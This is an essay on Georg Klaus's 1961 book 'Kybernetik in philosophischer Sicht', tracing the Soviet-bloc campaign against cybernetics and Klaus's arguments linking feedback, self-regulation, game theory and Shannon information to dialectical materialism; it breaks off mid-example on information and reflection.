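# Georg Klaus's "Kybernetik in philosophischer Sicht" (1961) and the Marxist reading of cybernetics

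## Why did cybernetics need a Marxist defence?

*Kybernetik in philosophischer Sicht* (Cybernetics from a Philosophical Point of View) is a book by Georg Klaus (1912–1974), a philosopher in the German Democratic Republic (GDR). Dietz Verlag, the publishing house of the ruling Socialist Unity Party (SED), published it in August 1961. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies, and the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in 1948. Klaus wanted to show that the new science was compatible with dialectical materialism, the official philosophy of the Soviet Union and its allies. In *Kybernetik in der DDR*, the historian Segal (2001) writes that Klaus went further and presented cybernetics as a confirmation of that philosophy. The first text on cybernetics that Segal could trace in the GDR was published in 1952, and its title called cybernetics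 a "science" of obscurantists.

### Feedback and purpose

Cybernetics grew out of a problem in gunnery. As Baker (2011) recounts in *Red Helmsman*, the US government's wartime research committee assigned Wiener to improve the aim of anti-aircraft guns, and he worked with the engineer Julian Bigelow. A shell takes time to reach its target, and a pilot under fire swerves, so no one can predict the aircraft's path with certainty. Wiener used the aircraft's past positions and the physical limits on its manoeuvres to extrapolate its most probable course, and had the gun correct its aim as new positions came in. He treated gun and aircraft as one closed system. The work had no immediate effect on the war, but Wiener kept this idea after he left the project in 1942.

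In 1943 Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology". Behaviourist psychologists had rejected talk of purpose as unscientific. The three men brought it back by explaining purposeful behaviour without requiring a mind, as the work of a system that responds continually to the results of its own actions. In a later paper Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a car following a man in order to run him down. They thought that replacing the driver with mechanical sense organs and controls would make no important difference to the analysis.

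This return of a system's output to its input is called feedback. Negative feedback reduces deviations. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target value and switches the heating or cooling to reduce the difference. Engineers call this closed circuit a control loop, in German *Regelkreis*. Rainer Thiel, one of Klaus's pupils, recalls in *Rainer Thiel und die Kybernetik* (Thiel 2020) that he noticed the principle at the age of ten in the lavatory cistern, where the float sinks with the water and opens the inlet, then rises and shuts it. Positive feedback increases deviations. Thiel's example is the vicious circle, and Baker's is a loudspeaker that screeches because the microphone keeps picking up its sound. Suppose a room is 8 degrees too warm and the loop changes the temperature by half the deviation at each step. Subtracting that half gives successive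 deviations of 8, 4, 2 and 1 degrees, while adding it gives 8, 12, 18 and 27.

The same mathematics describes a feedback loop whether it runs through brass, nerve tissue or a price list. This generality let cybernetics cover machines, organisms and economies, but it also alarmed Marxists.

### The case against cybernetics

Dialectical materialism holds that everything real is matter in motion and develops through inner contradictions, meaning conflicts between opposed tendencies within one thing, not logical inconsistencies. It also holds that changes in quantity become changes in quality at certain points, so living things obey laws that do not hold for machines, and societies obey laws of their own. Consciousness, on this view, reflects a material world that exists independently of it, a doctrine Lenin defended in *Materialism and Empirio-Criticism* (1908). Party philosophers of the early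 1950s also insisted on strict causal determination and regarded a society's science as a product of its economic order.

On 5 April 1952 the Moscow paper *Literaturnaya Gazeta* printed Mikhail Yaroshevsky's "Cybernetics – a 'Science' of Obscurantists", and the East German magazine *Neue Welt* published a translation a month later. Yaroshevsky wrote of "semanticists-cannibals" who concluded from Wiener's fantasies that the larger part of humanity had to die. He had not read Wiener. According to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*, he took his case largely from an earlier article by a writer named Agapov, after which Soviet libraries had withdrawn Wiener's book. In 1953 the Soviet philosophical journal *Voprosy filosofii* published a more substantial attack, *Кому служит кибернетика* (Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?), signed "Materialist".

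The simplest objection was that cybernetics came from the United States. The Soviet *Short Philosophical Dictionary* of 1954, in an entry Baker quotes, called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudo-science" and "an ideological weapon of imperialist reaction". If a society's economic base shapes its science, a theory from the leading capitalist country must serve capitalists. To show how, Materialist listed American university laboratories that did computing for the army and navy, and quoted Wiener's forecast that people of average ability would soon have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. Wiener meant the forecast as a warning, but Materialist took it as a description of what employers wanted, a factory without strikes.

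The most serious objection concerned reasoning by analogy, which is the basis of cybernetics. Materialist cited John Young, a London professor, who described the brain as a giant computing machine with 15 billion cells, where the largest existing model had 23,000 valves. On that view organisms and machines differ only in quantity, which leaves out the qualitative difference that dialecticians insist on. Materialist thought this set science back two hundred years to La Mettrie, the French author of *Man a Machine*, whose comparison had at least been progressive in its day because he used it against the belief in divine forces within the body. The French Marxist André Lentin, whom Materialist followed here, argued more exactly that cyberneticians transfer the forms of motion of one kind of matter to kinds in which other, higher laws apply.

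Another difficulty was the role cybernetics gave to chance. Wiener had used probabilities to predict an aircraft's path, and cyberneticians assumed that the environment disturbs a system unpredictably while the system's regulators keep it stable. Segal judges that this indeterminism was wholly irreconcilable with the Marxism of the time. Feelings about the issue were strong enough that the French Marxist weekly *Les Lettres françaises* gave its front page of 18 June 1953 to the physicist Louis de Broglie's return to determinism in atomic physics.

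In physiology, cybernetics conflicted with Ivan Pavlov's theory of reflexes, which Soviet philosophers regarded as the scientific foundation of a materialist psychology. Pavlov explained behaviour by inborn and acquired responses to stimuli, with speech as a second system of signals that only humans possess. Segal notes that Pavlov's theory made no provision for feedback. Wiener, however, saw no reason why a computing machine could not display conditioned reflexes, and the British philosopher John Wisdom wrote in 1951 that neurology could now take a step beyond Pavlov. Lentin called cybernetics a weapon of the cold war against Pavlov.

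Economists had a separate worry, that cybernetics might be used to justify capitalism. If negative feedback can keep a system stable with nobody in command, perhaps it can do the same for a market, where a high price draws in supply and the added supply brings the price down. In 1952 *Scientific American* published a diagram of Keynes's model of the economy as a set of feedback loops. In Segal's reading, the diagram also lent the model legitimacy. Feedback loops are weak grounds for justifying an economy, because it may just as well contain positive feedback that drives it into a crisis. Still, it was easy to suspect that self-regulation was just capitalism described in technical terms.

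The last difficulty was Wiener's own claim, in *Cybernetics*, that information is neither matter nor energy, and that no materialism which ignores this can survive. The American engineer Claude Shannon had defined information in 1948 as a measure of the uncertainty that a message removes, whatever the message means. If everything real is matter in motion, it is hard to see where information belongs. Critics invoked Lenin's complaint about physicists who let matter vanish until only equations remained. Klaus-Dieter Wüstneck, an East German philosopher, told Segal decades later that Wiener's remark had been a thorn in the flesh. Klaus would answer it by connecting information with the relation between matter and consciousness.

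The charges against cybernetics were hard to reconcile. Gerovitch (2001), in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, shows that critics called it mechanistic because it reduced life and society to mechanical processes, and idealistic because it admitted non-material entities such as information. Each charge had some basis. But the same critics praised the computer as a real scientific achievement, and Materialist reported that Soviet builders were using such machines with success. Gerovitch argues that Soviet specialists took advantage of this by conceding the philosophy of cybernetics to its enemies and treating computing as purely technical.

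The campaign was narrower than its language suggests. Segal found that it was mostly the work of people in the humanities, and that *Pravda* printed no article on the subject. Scientists could work on cybernetic problems if they avoided the word. The 1953 Russian translation of Shannon's papers avoided the words "information", "entropy" and even "mathematical". Krushanov (2021), in *К истории кибернетики в СССР* (On the History of Cybernetics in the USSR), proposes completely revising the belief that Soviet philosophers persecuted the field. Even on this milder reading, nobody could openly apply cybernetics to organisms or societies until someone had dealt with the philosophical objections.

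### Kolman's lecture

Stalin died in 1953, and in the spring of 1954 the party's Central Committee criticised dogmatism in the agricultural sciences. On 19 November 1954, Arnošt (Ernst) Kolman lectured on the question "What is cybernetics?" at the Central Committee's Academy of Social Sciences in Moscow. Kolman was an odd champion of cybernetics, because he had once been, by Segal's account, a feared Stalinist, and had sided with the agronomist Trofim Lysenko against the use of statistics in genetics.

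In the abridged Czech text of the lecture, *Co je to kybernetika* (1956), Kolman grants that American publicity for cybernetics was excessive and that reactionaries exploited it. But he doubted that the other side would build institutes, call congresses and found journals merely to discredit Pavlov, when ordinary propaganda was cheaper. He set aside Wiener's political and philosophical opinions as not decisive.

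The defence relied mainly on Kolman's definition of cybernetics as the study of processes that differ in nature but agree in quantitative form, and so can be investigated together. There were respectable precedents for this. The theory of oscillations covers mechanical, electrical, seismic and physiological vibrations alike, and Marx himself had hoped to find the laws of economic crises by analysing the rise and fall of price curves. James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a constant speed, and the automatic pilot, which turns a deviation from course into a movement of the rudder, were cases of the same kind. The definition answers the objection from analogy at its strongest point, because one can say that a nerve and a servomechanism obey the same equation without denying that they differ in quality.

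He treated information in the same sober way. To find a picture in a book of 1,024 pages, one can leaf through every page, or keep halving the remaining pages and asking whether the picture is in the first half. With halving, ten yes-or-no answers are enough, because 1,024 is two to the tenth power. The number of answers doesn't depend on what the picture shows.

*Voprosy filosofii* printed Kolman's lecture in 1955, and at Klaus's instigation it appeared the same year in the GDR, in the scientific supplement of the journal *Forum*. A second German translation followed in 1956 in *Sowjetwissenschaft*. Judging by the page numbers in Segal's notes, it came directly after a translation of Materialist's attack, to which the lecture replied. The physiologist Hans Drischel recalled in 1963 that the lecture had broken the ice. Segal (2009) suggests in *Programmer un pays* that Kolman may have been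 transferred to Prague as punishment for it.

Argument alone would probably not have rehabilitated cybernetics. By the early 1950s Soviet work on nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and anti-missile defence depended on heavy calculation, and according to Gerovitch the first large Soviet computers went almost entirely to these programmes. Vice-Admiral Aksel Berg wrote a confidential report on cybernetics. Sergei Sobolev, who ran the mathematical side of the atomic institute, wrote an article with Aleksei Lyapunov and Anatoly Kitov that openly supported it. Industry had its own reasons to support the field, as Nikita Khrushchev called for automation at the Soviet party congress in 1956 and set up a ministry for it. It also helped that Wiener had attacked McCarthyism and nuclear weapons, which made it difficult to present him as a servant of imperialism.

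### Klaus's way to the book

Few in the GDR could question Klaus's record. A railwayman's son from Nuremberg, he began to study mathematics at Erlangen in 1932. The Nazis arrested him the next year for his work in the Communist Party and held him in prison and later in Dachau. His former student Franz (2013), in *»Die marxistischen Klassiker sind keine Kirchenväter«*, dates his release to 1938, while Baker dates it to April 1939. His 1948 doctoral thesis at Jena dealt with isomorphism, or sameness of structure, in the theory of knowledge, which is close to the idea on which cybernetics rests. At a conference in Jena in 1951 he defended mathematical logic, which was also suspected of being bourgeois. In 1953 he became professor of logic and epistemology at the Humboldt University in Berlin.

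Klaus knew no Russian but read English and French. Thiel remembers him holding up Wiener's *Cybernetics* before his students as early as 1951. He came to value most the work of W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, and his handwritten notes on Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) survive. Unlike Yaroshevsky, he therefore knew cybernetics from its original texts.

Klaus's first publication on cybernetics was a 1957 lecture, *Elektronengehirn gegen Menschengehirn?* (Electronic Brain against Human Brain?). He presented cybernetics as a theory of the new computing machines and, like Kolman, compared its importance with that of atomic energy. Heinz Liebscher, another pupil, saw the lecture as opposing both people who vulgarised cybernetics into a mechanical materialism and people who rejected it in the name of a sham dialectics.

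In July 1958 Klaus made the case for cybernetics in *Einheit*, the SED's theoretical journal, with "Zu einigen Problemen der Kybernetik" (On Some Problems of Cybernetics). Segal reads the article as a deliberate strategy for winning over the comrades. For the first seven of its fifteen pages, Klaus writes about Marx and the Soviet Union without using the word "cybernetics". He then reminds readers that the Americans could not have developed the atomic bomb without their computer ENIAC, and compares speeds in multiplications per second: 250 for ENIAC, 3,000 for the Swedish BESK and 8,000 for the Soviet BESM. He adds that there would have been no Sputnik without computers. He turns only then to thinking machines, Shannon's theory and the likeness between human, animal and machine from which the concept of cybernetics arose.

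Klaus's order of argument forestalls objections to the American origin of cybernetics, since the fastest machine on his list is in Moscow. He also reproduced Shannon's diagram of communication without the source of noise. Whatever his reason, this left out random disturbance, which troubled determinists. The article could not settle the philosophical questions, and resistance continued. The physicist Robert Rompe and the biologist Samuel Mitja Rapoport spoke against cybernetics in the Academy of Sciences, and other scientists feared for the boundaries of their disciplines.

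Klaus then made bolder claims. On 15 October 1960 *Neues Deutschland*, the party's daily newspaper, published his article "Regelkreise und Organismen" (Control Loops and Organisms). One section was headed "Confirmation of dialectical materialism", and in another he argued that robots cannot think dialectically. On this account, cybernetics could support Marxist philosophy but not replace it.

The last step was a consultation on "Cybernetics, Philosophy and Society" that Klaus organised with the journal *Einheit* in April 1961. More than thirty scholars from different fields came. Thiel had drawn up a list of speakers, and recalls someone asking whether it included anyone from outside the party, since the comrades could say what they wanted to say together with non-members. Klaus put forward twelve theses and had the meeting approve them. Segal reports that Klaus devoted the sixth to *Materialism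 and Empirio-Criticism*, the book that critics had used against Wiener, and to Lenin's view in it that modern science was about to give birth to dialectical materialism. In his report, a 32-page supplement to the journal, Thiel blamed dogmatic social scientists and some editors for the GDR's backwardness in cybernetics. He described the meeting as a break in the history of East German cybernetics.

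*Kybernetik in philosophischer Sicht* followed four months later. Thiel had the impression that Walter Ulbricht, the SED leader, supported the effort, though very few comrades understood it. Khrushchev explicitly endorsed cybernetics only after the book was out, at the Soviet party congress that October.

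## How does Klaus fit feedback and self-regulation into dialectics?

### The plan of the book

In Segal's outline of *Kybernetik in philosophischer Sicht*, Klaus begins by showing how deeply the idea of steering is rooted in Marxism. He points to *The German Ideology*, in which Marx and Engels call on workers to take over the means of production and so achieve "self-activity". He then distinguishes four aspects of cybernetics: control, systems, information and games. At the end he proposes that a control loop is equivalent to a dialectical unity, feedback to the dialectical relation between cause and effect, and information to the relation between matter and consciousness.

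The passage from Marx and Engels is weak evidence, since workers can act for themselves without forming a control loop. Klaus's definition of cybernetics is more useful. He defines it as the theory of the connection between possible dynamic self-regulating systems and their subsystems (1963 printing, cited in Suhr's 1967 *Ansätze zur kybernetischen Betrachtung von Recht und Staat*, a West German legal scholar's review of early attempts to apply cybernetics to law). A dynamic system changes state over time, and it regulates itself if it counteracts disturbances without outside help.

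Because Klaus's definition covers "possible" systems, cybernetics studies forms of organisation that might exist, much as geometry studies figures. Physiologists or economists must find out whether a particular nerve or factory has such a form. Like Kolman before him, Klaus could therefore compare organisms with machines without claiming that they are the same kind of thing. In his 1959 introduction to the Russian translation of Ashby, the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov described cybernetics as dealing with systems of any nature that can receive, store and process information and use it for control. Klaus's definition centres instead on self-regulation, which is easier to connect with dialectics.

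### The control loop as a unity of opposites

The opposites in a dialectical contradiction are supposed to depend on each other as well as exclude each other, and it is not obvious that a thermostat contains such opposites. Thiel (2001), in *Die Pattern der Dialektik als gemeinsamer Gegenstand von Philosophie, Mathematik und Kybernetik*, makes the best case that it does by dividing the control loop into pairs. The loop and the disturbance form one pair, because a draught from the window counts as a disturbance only where something is holding the temperature to a target. The controller and the room form another, and each of them has an input opposed to its output. In all four relations, the two sides change in dependence on each other.

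Thiel himself points out a limit to the comparison. The outputs of a feedback loop may rise and fall, but the controller and the controlled object stay the same, whereas the contradiction Marx describes between capital and labour is a conflict that changes both sides. An engineer can also remove a thermostat without changing the room, but wage workers cannot exist without employers.

The equivalence between feedback and the interaction of cause and effect is stronger. Suhr explains it by contrasting steering with regulation. Steering runs in a straight line from cause to effect, so a steered process cannot respond to a disturbance that nobody foresaw. In regulation, the effect acts back on its cause. For example, when a thermostat measures a fall in temperature, that fall causes the heating that reverses it. The circle consists entirely of ordinary causal steps, each later than the one before.

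Marxists had long said of almost everything that cause and effect change places. Thiel (2007), in *Zur Lehrbarkeit dialektischen Denkens*, complains that philosophers still took their idea of interaction from Newton's mechanics, where every action has an equal reaction. He adds that not all interaction is feedback, and that the philosophers' idea remains a poor one without the concept of feedback. Two colliding billiard balls, for example, act on each other, but neither corrects the other's course. Cybernetics thus gave dialecticians a new distinction between interactions that damp a change, those that amplify it and those that do neither.

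### Purpose without foresight

In 1960, a year before the book, Klaus published an article in the *Deutsche Zeitschrift für Philosophie* on the relation between causality and teleology, the explanation of events by their purposes. Teleology poses an old problem. If a plant turns in order to reach the light, a future state seems to explain the turning, but a future state cannot cause a present one. Some philosophers concluded that living things contain a non-material principle that aims at ends. Strict materialists denied that anything in nature has ends.

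Feedback offers a middle way between these positions, as Wiener and his colleagues had seen in 1943. A thermostat's goal exists in the present, as the setting of a dial, rather than as a future event. Every cause precedes its effect, yet the process as a whole is directed at a goal, because it reaches the same temperature from many starting points and despite many kinds of interference. Suhr cites Klaus's article for the kinship between dialectics and feedback, and Thiel recalls that cybernetics helped philosophers around 1960 understand how interaction and goal-directedness are connected.

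The control loop explains how a system pursues a goal but not where the goal comes from. In a machine, a person sets it. For organisms, a materialist can appeal to natural selection, but the source of a society's goals is a political question that the control loop does not help answer. Suhr warns against fixating on loops with a given target, and thinks that learning from experience is probably the more original form of feedback.

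### The homeostat and the defence of determinism

Ashby had built a machine, the homeostat, that could stabilise itself. It consisted of four electrical units, each with a needle and each acting on the other three. If a needle moved too far from the centre, a switch changed that unit's connections to another setting, using random values Ashby had put in beforehand. The switching continued until the machine reached a combination of settings in which all the needles came to rest.

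Blind search of this kind takes far too long in a large system. If ten units each have an even chance of finding a stable setting at every trial, and all ten must succeed at once, the search takes 1,024 trials on average. If each unit can keep a good setting while the others go on searching, the average falls to about five. Ashby called a system of such partly independent subsystems "multistable". Segal notes that Klaus often referred to this idea, and in 1961 Klaus also reviewed a new edition of *Design for a Brain*, where Ashby had set out these ideas.

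Klaus needed multistability to answer the objection to determinism based on chance. According to Segal, he replied that control loops keep a system stable despite noise and outside disturbances, and that cybernetics therefore confirms determinism. Multistability strengthens this argument because a disturbance in one part of a multistable system need not upset the rest.

The reply changes what determinism means. In the strict sense, the state of the world at one moment fixes every later event. Stability means only that a system will reach the same outcome whichever disturbances arrive, provided they are not too large. The thermostat would work just as well if the disturbances were pure chance, so its success is not evidence that chance is unreal. The homeostat even relies on random settings to reach its goal. Klaus could fairly claim that lawful results do not require every detail to follow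 a law. For a Marxist this may be the more useful doctrine, because it allows general tendencies in history without making each event inevitable.

### Black boxes, models and trial and error

Segal reports that Klaus also wanted cybernetics to extend the methods of dialectical materialism, and names three: the black box, the cybernetic analogy, and trial and error.

Treating something as a black box means studying what it does without opening it. The investigator varies the inputs, records the outputs and looks for a rule that connects them. Suhr describes how the box gradually turns white as someone becomes able to reproduce those connections, either in thought or on a computer. This method suits the study of a living brain, which nobody can take apart while it works. But different mechanisms may produce the same outputs, so a correct rule doesn't establish what is inside. Segal mentions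 that Klaus replaced the older opposition of matter and energy with the pair of function and structure. The black box shows why he needed both terms, since an investigator can learn a system's function without knowing its structure.

The cybernetic analogy replaces a thing with a model of the same form. In a 1962 speech, Klaus spoke of the "mathematical imitation of dialectical contradictions". An unnamed young philosopher later objected that mathematics was a prime example of anti-dialectics. He argued that mathematics is really set theory, in which an object either belongs to a set or does not. Thiel (2003), in *Georg Klaus, die Dialektik, die Mathematik und das lösbare Problem disziplinärer Philosophie*, answers that the critic had quoted page 1 of a textbook, and that Klaus drew on analysis and algebra, which deal with change and with relations. Besides, consistent sentences can describe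 a conflict between employers and workers, and so can consistent equations.

The homeostat finds a stable setting by trial and error, which resembles the Marxist principle that practice is the test of knowledge. The resemblance is partial because Marx and Lenin expected practice to test theories, and the homeostat has no theory of why the setting works.

### Can a game represent the class struggle?

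Game theory studies situations in which each side's best choice depends on what the other side does. Klaus, a strong chess player, counted it as part of cybernetics, though many in the West treated it as a separate subject. According to Segal, he argued that game theory can simulate the class struggle.

Such a model can describe an invented wage dispute in which a union may bargain or strike and an employer may concede or resist. The numbers represent what the workers gain and the employer loses.

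| | Employer concedes | Employer resists |
|---|---|---|
| Union bargains | 3 | 2 |
| Union strikes | 1 | 4 |

If the union bargains, the employer does best to resist. If the employer resists, the union does best to strike. The employer then does best to concede, and once it concedes, the union does best to bargain, so the reasoning goes in a circle. If the 4 becomes a 1, so that strikes fail, the reasoning stops with the union bargaining and the employer resisting, because neither can do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call such a pair of choices a saddle point.

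Thiel found this difference philosophically interesting. A game with a saddle point has a determinate result, though no mechanical force produces it, while a single round of a game without one is wholly undetermined. John von Neumann had shown that a mixture of choices solves the problem for repeated rounds. In the first version of the dispute, a union that chooses at random, bargaining three times out of four, gains 2.5 on average whatever the employer does.

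The game leaves out too much to model class struggle. Both sides usually lose from a strike, so one side's loss is not the other's gain. More seriously, the table fixes the players, their options and the payoffs in advance, whereas Marx expected the struggle to change all of these and eventually abolish the players. The game can therefore represent a round of wage talks but not a revolution. Thiel made a similar point in 2007, writing that game theory only selects among variants while the opposition stays constant. Klaus returned to the subject in his 1968 book *Spieltheorie in philosophischer Sicht*, and Thiel credits him and his collaborator Liebscher with presenting games there as a further mathematical model of dialectical contradictions.

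### Stability and change

Several of these objections stem from a general difficulty. A control loop preserves a state, whereas dialectics is supposed to explain how one state gives way to another of a different kind. If Klaus modelled society on the thermostat, he would seem to have turned a theory of revolution into a theory of stability.

Thiel replies that stability is a form of motion. Marx looked for the mechanism that keeps a society unchanged, where everyday observers simply credit tradition. He wrote that people in the old self-sustaining communities of Asia had no need of roads, and that the lack of roads kept them isolated, so they continued to have no need of them. Nothing appears to happen, but the two conditions continually reproduce each other. Klaus and Thiel collected similar examples in a joint article of 1962. These examples show that Marx thought in feedback loops before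 the term existed, but they do not explain how such a community ends.

In an illustration that is not Klaus's own, the room is again 8 degrees too warm, and its target is 20 degrees. At each step the controller removes a fraction *k* of the deviation, which leaves 1 − *k* times the old deviation.

| *k* | Successive deviations | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | approaches the target |
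| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | swings, but settles |
| 2 | 8, −8, 8, −8 | swings for ever |
| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | swings more and more widely |

The controller pushes against the deviation in every row, so the feedback is always negative. With *k* at 2.5 it overcorrects, and the room goes from 28 degrees to 8, then to 38, then to 7 below zero, when the water in the pipes freezes and the heating system fails. Real feedback loops behave this way when their information arrives late. Pohlmann's *Thermodynamik offener Systeme und Selbstorganisationsphänomene* (2007) describes a controller that receives its measurements one second late and so keeps correcting an error that has already gone. The swings die away at a gain of 1 but grow at a gain of 2.

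Klaus's *Wörterbuch der Kybernetik*, a 1968 dictionary of cybernetics, defines such a process in dialectical terms, as growing oscillations that carry a system beyond the limits of its stability and destroy its quality, that is, what makes it the kind of system it is. In the table, raising *k* from 1.9 to 2.1 is a small change in quantity, but it crosses the threshold of 2, above which the loop destroys itself instead of restoring itself. This is a clear case of the dialectical law that changes in quantity become changes in quality, and it arises within control theory, with no outside force to break the machine.

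Still, frozen pipes are a breakdown and not a higher stage of heating. Klaus's own mathematics in 1961 had the same limitation. Thiel reports that he considered a pair of linear differential equations, equivalent to the simplest model of an arms race by the English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky*, d*y*/d*t* = *lx*

Here *x* and *y* are the arsenals of two hostile states, and *k* and *l* are positive numbers. Each state arms at a rate proportional to the other's arsenal, so each causes the other's growth. The two sides oppose and sustain each other, as in a dialectical opposition. But the arsenals grow without end, because the equations leave out anything that could stop them, such as war, bankruptcy or a treaty. Thiel concludes that the equations model an opposition but not yet a contradiction, which must include the opposition's development. Modelling that development requires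 non-linear equations, in which effects are not proportional to their causes and a single course can split into two.

By Thiel's account, Klaus acknowledged in the book that his example was simple and pointed to the possibility of non-linear models, which can settle into new stable states, including ones that nobody wants and nobody can reverse. He also had a better answer in the homeostat. When its needles leave their limits, the machine changes its own connections and becomes a system with different behaviour, rather than just returning to its old state or breaking. Suhr gives a political example of learning through disturbance. After parliaments in the Weimar Republic had brought down chancellors without agreeing on successors, the West German constitution allowed parliament to dismiss a chancellor only by electing a new one. The rules of the new system preserve a lesson from the old disturbance,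 which is close to what Hegel meant by saying that development both cancels and preserves.

### Compatibility and confirmation

These replies make it hard to argue that cybernetics contradicts dialectics. Klaus also wanted cybernetics to confirm dialectics. Segal finds in Klaus's work the view that the "bourgeois" cybernetician develops dialectical materialism without knowing it.

Suhr, citing Klaus, accepted that feedback and dialectics are related, and traced feedback to Hegel's ideas of reciprocal action and of a thing that closes upon itself. But Hegel was an idealist, so if the control loop fits his dialectic as well as it fits Marx's, it is not evidence for one over the other. Suhr also thought the fit was often blurred, and warned that loose thinking about feedback has the same dangers as loose dialectical thinking, because with enough ingenuity one can find a circle anywhere. The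 remark about the unknowing cybernetician weakens Klaus's case further, because it allows him to count a scientist's results as support while disregarding the scientist's own view of what they mean.

Klaus's strongest argument is about purpose. Materialists had argued that goal-directed behaviour needs no non-material agent, and engineers then built machines that pursued goals by electrical and mechanical means alone. These machines remove the main reason for thinking that organisms could not work in the same way, though they do not prove that organisms do. This is evidence for materialism, but it gives less support to the dialectical part of the doctrine, since a materialist with no interest in Hegel could welcome it just as readily.

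Klaus was more careful about dialectics in the book than his slogans suggest. In a passage Thiel quotes, he calls the outputs of linear feedback systems "mathematical representations of certain types of dialectical contradictions". He then says he believes that all dialectical contradictions can be modelled mathematically, but calls this a hypothesis. Read this way, the equivalences are a research programme, which can be judged by whether the models reveal anything about a conflict that its participants did not already know. Even complete success would show only that mathematics can express dialectics, not that the world is dialectical.

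## Are information and thinking machines compatible with materialism?

A control loop works only if its parts send each other messages. A materialist who accepts control loops therefore has to explain what kind of thing a message carries and decide whether a machine that handles messages could think.

### Shannon's measure

Shannon tied information to probability. A message that had the probability *p* before it arrived carries −log₂ *p* bits, so an unlikely message carries more than an expected one. For a source with several possible messages, the average is

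*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of each message and the sum runs over all of them. A fair coin has two outcomes with a probability of 1/2, and each carries 1 bit, so *H* is 1 bit. If a source chooses among eight equally likely messages, each has a probability of 1/8 and carries 3 bits. Three yes-or-no answers would single it out, as ten did in Kolman's search through a book. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten yields only 0.47 bits per toss on average, because its result seldom surprises anyone.

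The formula uses only probabilities, so a string of a thousand digits carries no information if the receiver could have predicted all of it. If war and peace are equally likely, a telegram announcing one of them carries 1 bit, the same as the coin toss.

In his 1958 article in *Einheit*, Klaus pointed out an analogy between information and thermodynamic entropy. He wrote, in words Segal quotes, that information content is "formally a negative entropy". The entropy of a gas depends on how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with its volume, temperature and other measurable features. Suppose 100 molecules can move anywhere in a box. Someone who learns that all of them are in the left half rules out one of two possibilities for each molecule, and so gains 100 bits. Compressing the gas into the left half at constant temperature lowers its entropy by a proportional amount. The analogy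 helps a materialist because it connects information, which can seem immaterial, with physics. But Klaus wrote "formally", and two quantities can obey the same formula without being the same thing.

### Neither matter nor energy

Wiener's remark that information is neither matter nor energy came at the end of a comparison. The brain, he wrote, does not secrete thought as the liver secretes bile, nor does it give off thought as a muscle gives off energy. Marxists could agree about the bile, since they too dismissed that theory as vulgar materialism. Their difficulty lay in three statements that seemed impossible to hold together:

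1. Only matter and its properties exist.
2. Information is neither matter nor energy.
3. Information is real, since engineers measure it and machines respond to it.

If all three are true, something real appears to be neither matter nor a property of matter, which the first statement rules out. Energy had not caused this difficulty because, as Baker explains, philosophers in the Soviet bloc followed Engels in treating it as an attribute of matter, with no existence of its own. Information was harder to place because the same message can pass from ink to electric pulses to a voice, and seems to belong to none of them.

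One response was to define cybernetics without the concept of information. The Soviet mathematician A. A. Markov defined it as the general theory of causal networks. A causal network has finitely many nodes, each with finitely many possible states, and the states at one moment determine those at the next, at least with a certain probability. Székely (1963), in *A kibernetika néhány filozófiai problémájáról* (On Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics), reports from a consultation with Markov that Markov left information out on purpose. Mathematicians had exactly defined the quantity of information, but nobody had exactly defined its qualitative side.

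Klaus kept the concept of information, and according to Segal, his 1961 book equated it with the relation between matter and consciousness. This has an advantage, because a relation needs no substance of its own, just as the relation between a father and a son is not a third person. But the proposal is too narrow as a general account of information, because a thermometer's signal to a heater carries information in Shannon's sense although neither device has a mind. Klaus may have meant the equivalence only as an analogy, or may have been considering only the information that people use.

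A decade later Klaus gave a different answer. In his entry on information in the *Marxistisch-leninistisches Wörterbuch der Philosophie* (1972), a philosophical dictionary that Baker quotes, he conceded a good deal to Wiener, agreeing that information is not a physical object and cannot be reduced to processes of substance or energy. But he denied that it forms a "third realm of being". He wrote that substance and energy are essential aspects of matter, and that cybernetics had discovered a third, information. He also called information "a property of properties".

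The answer depends on what "matter" means. Lenin defined it as objective reality, or whatever exists independently of consciousness, while Wiener meant stuff that can be weighed. In Wiener's sense, the shape of a key is neither matter nor energy, yet nobody thinks the shape exists apart from the key. Wiener's claim that information is neither matter nor energy conflicts with materialism only if everything material is either stuff or energy, and Klaus rejected that assumption.

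The phrase "property of properties" is the more helpful part of the entry. Redness is a property of a flag, and being a colour is a property of redness. In the same way, lying heads up is a property of a coin, and having a probability of one half is a property of lying heads up. Shannon's measure belongs at this second level, so the bit can't be found by weighing the coin. This also explains how ink and electric pulses can carry the same message, since they share a pattern but not a substance. However, the phrase fits poorly with the "third aspect" of matter, which would place information beside substance and energy rather than one level above them.

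The entry succeeds modestly as a defence of materialism, because one can accept everything Shannon proved without believing in anything that exists apart from material things. But Baker also finds that Klaus's theory was functionally and experimentally equivalent to the Western one, which weakens it as an explanation. An idealist could use the same equations and call information an aspect of mind, so to that extent Klaus gave the problem a new name without solving it.

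He also left a problem about probability unresolved. A coin toss carries 1 bit for someone waiting to hear the result and none for someone who has already seen it. The amount of information depends on the receiver as well as the coin, so information looks more like a relation, as in the 1961 proposal, than like something a piece of matter has by itself. This is compatible with materialism, because receivers are material too, but the dictionary's formula does not make it clear.

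### Information and reflection

If consciousness reflects a world that exists independently of it, as Lenin held, some process must connect the two, and the transmission of information is an obvious candidate. Székely hoped that cybernetics would make the relation between matter and consciousness more concrete without changing the materialist view of it. Csizmas (1971), in *Cybernetics — Marxism — Jurisprudence*, cites a Soviet article by N. I. Zhukov on information in the light of Lenin's theory, along with several attempts from the early 1960s to define the concept. In the GDR, the *Deutsche Zeitschrift für Philosophie* published Helmut Metzler's *Information in kybernetischer und philosophischer Sicht* (1962). Peter Kirschenmann later included reflection (*Widerspiegelung*) in the title of his book *Kybernetik, Information, Widerspiegelung* (1969).

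Shannon's theory provides a measure of how closely one thing tracks another, which Lenin's lacked. The measure is the uncertainty before a report minus the uncertainty that remains after it. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and a barometer's errors, if any, are equally common in both.

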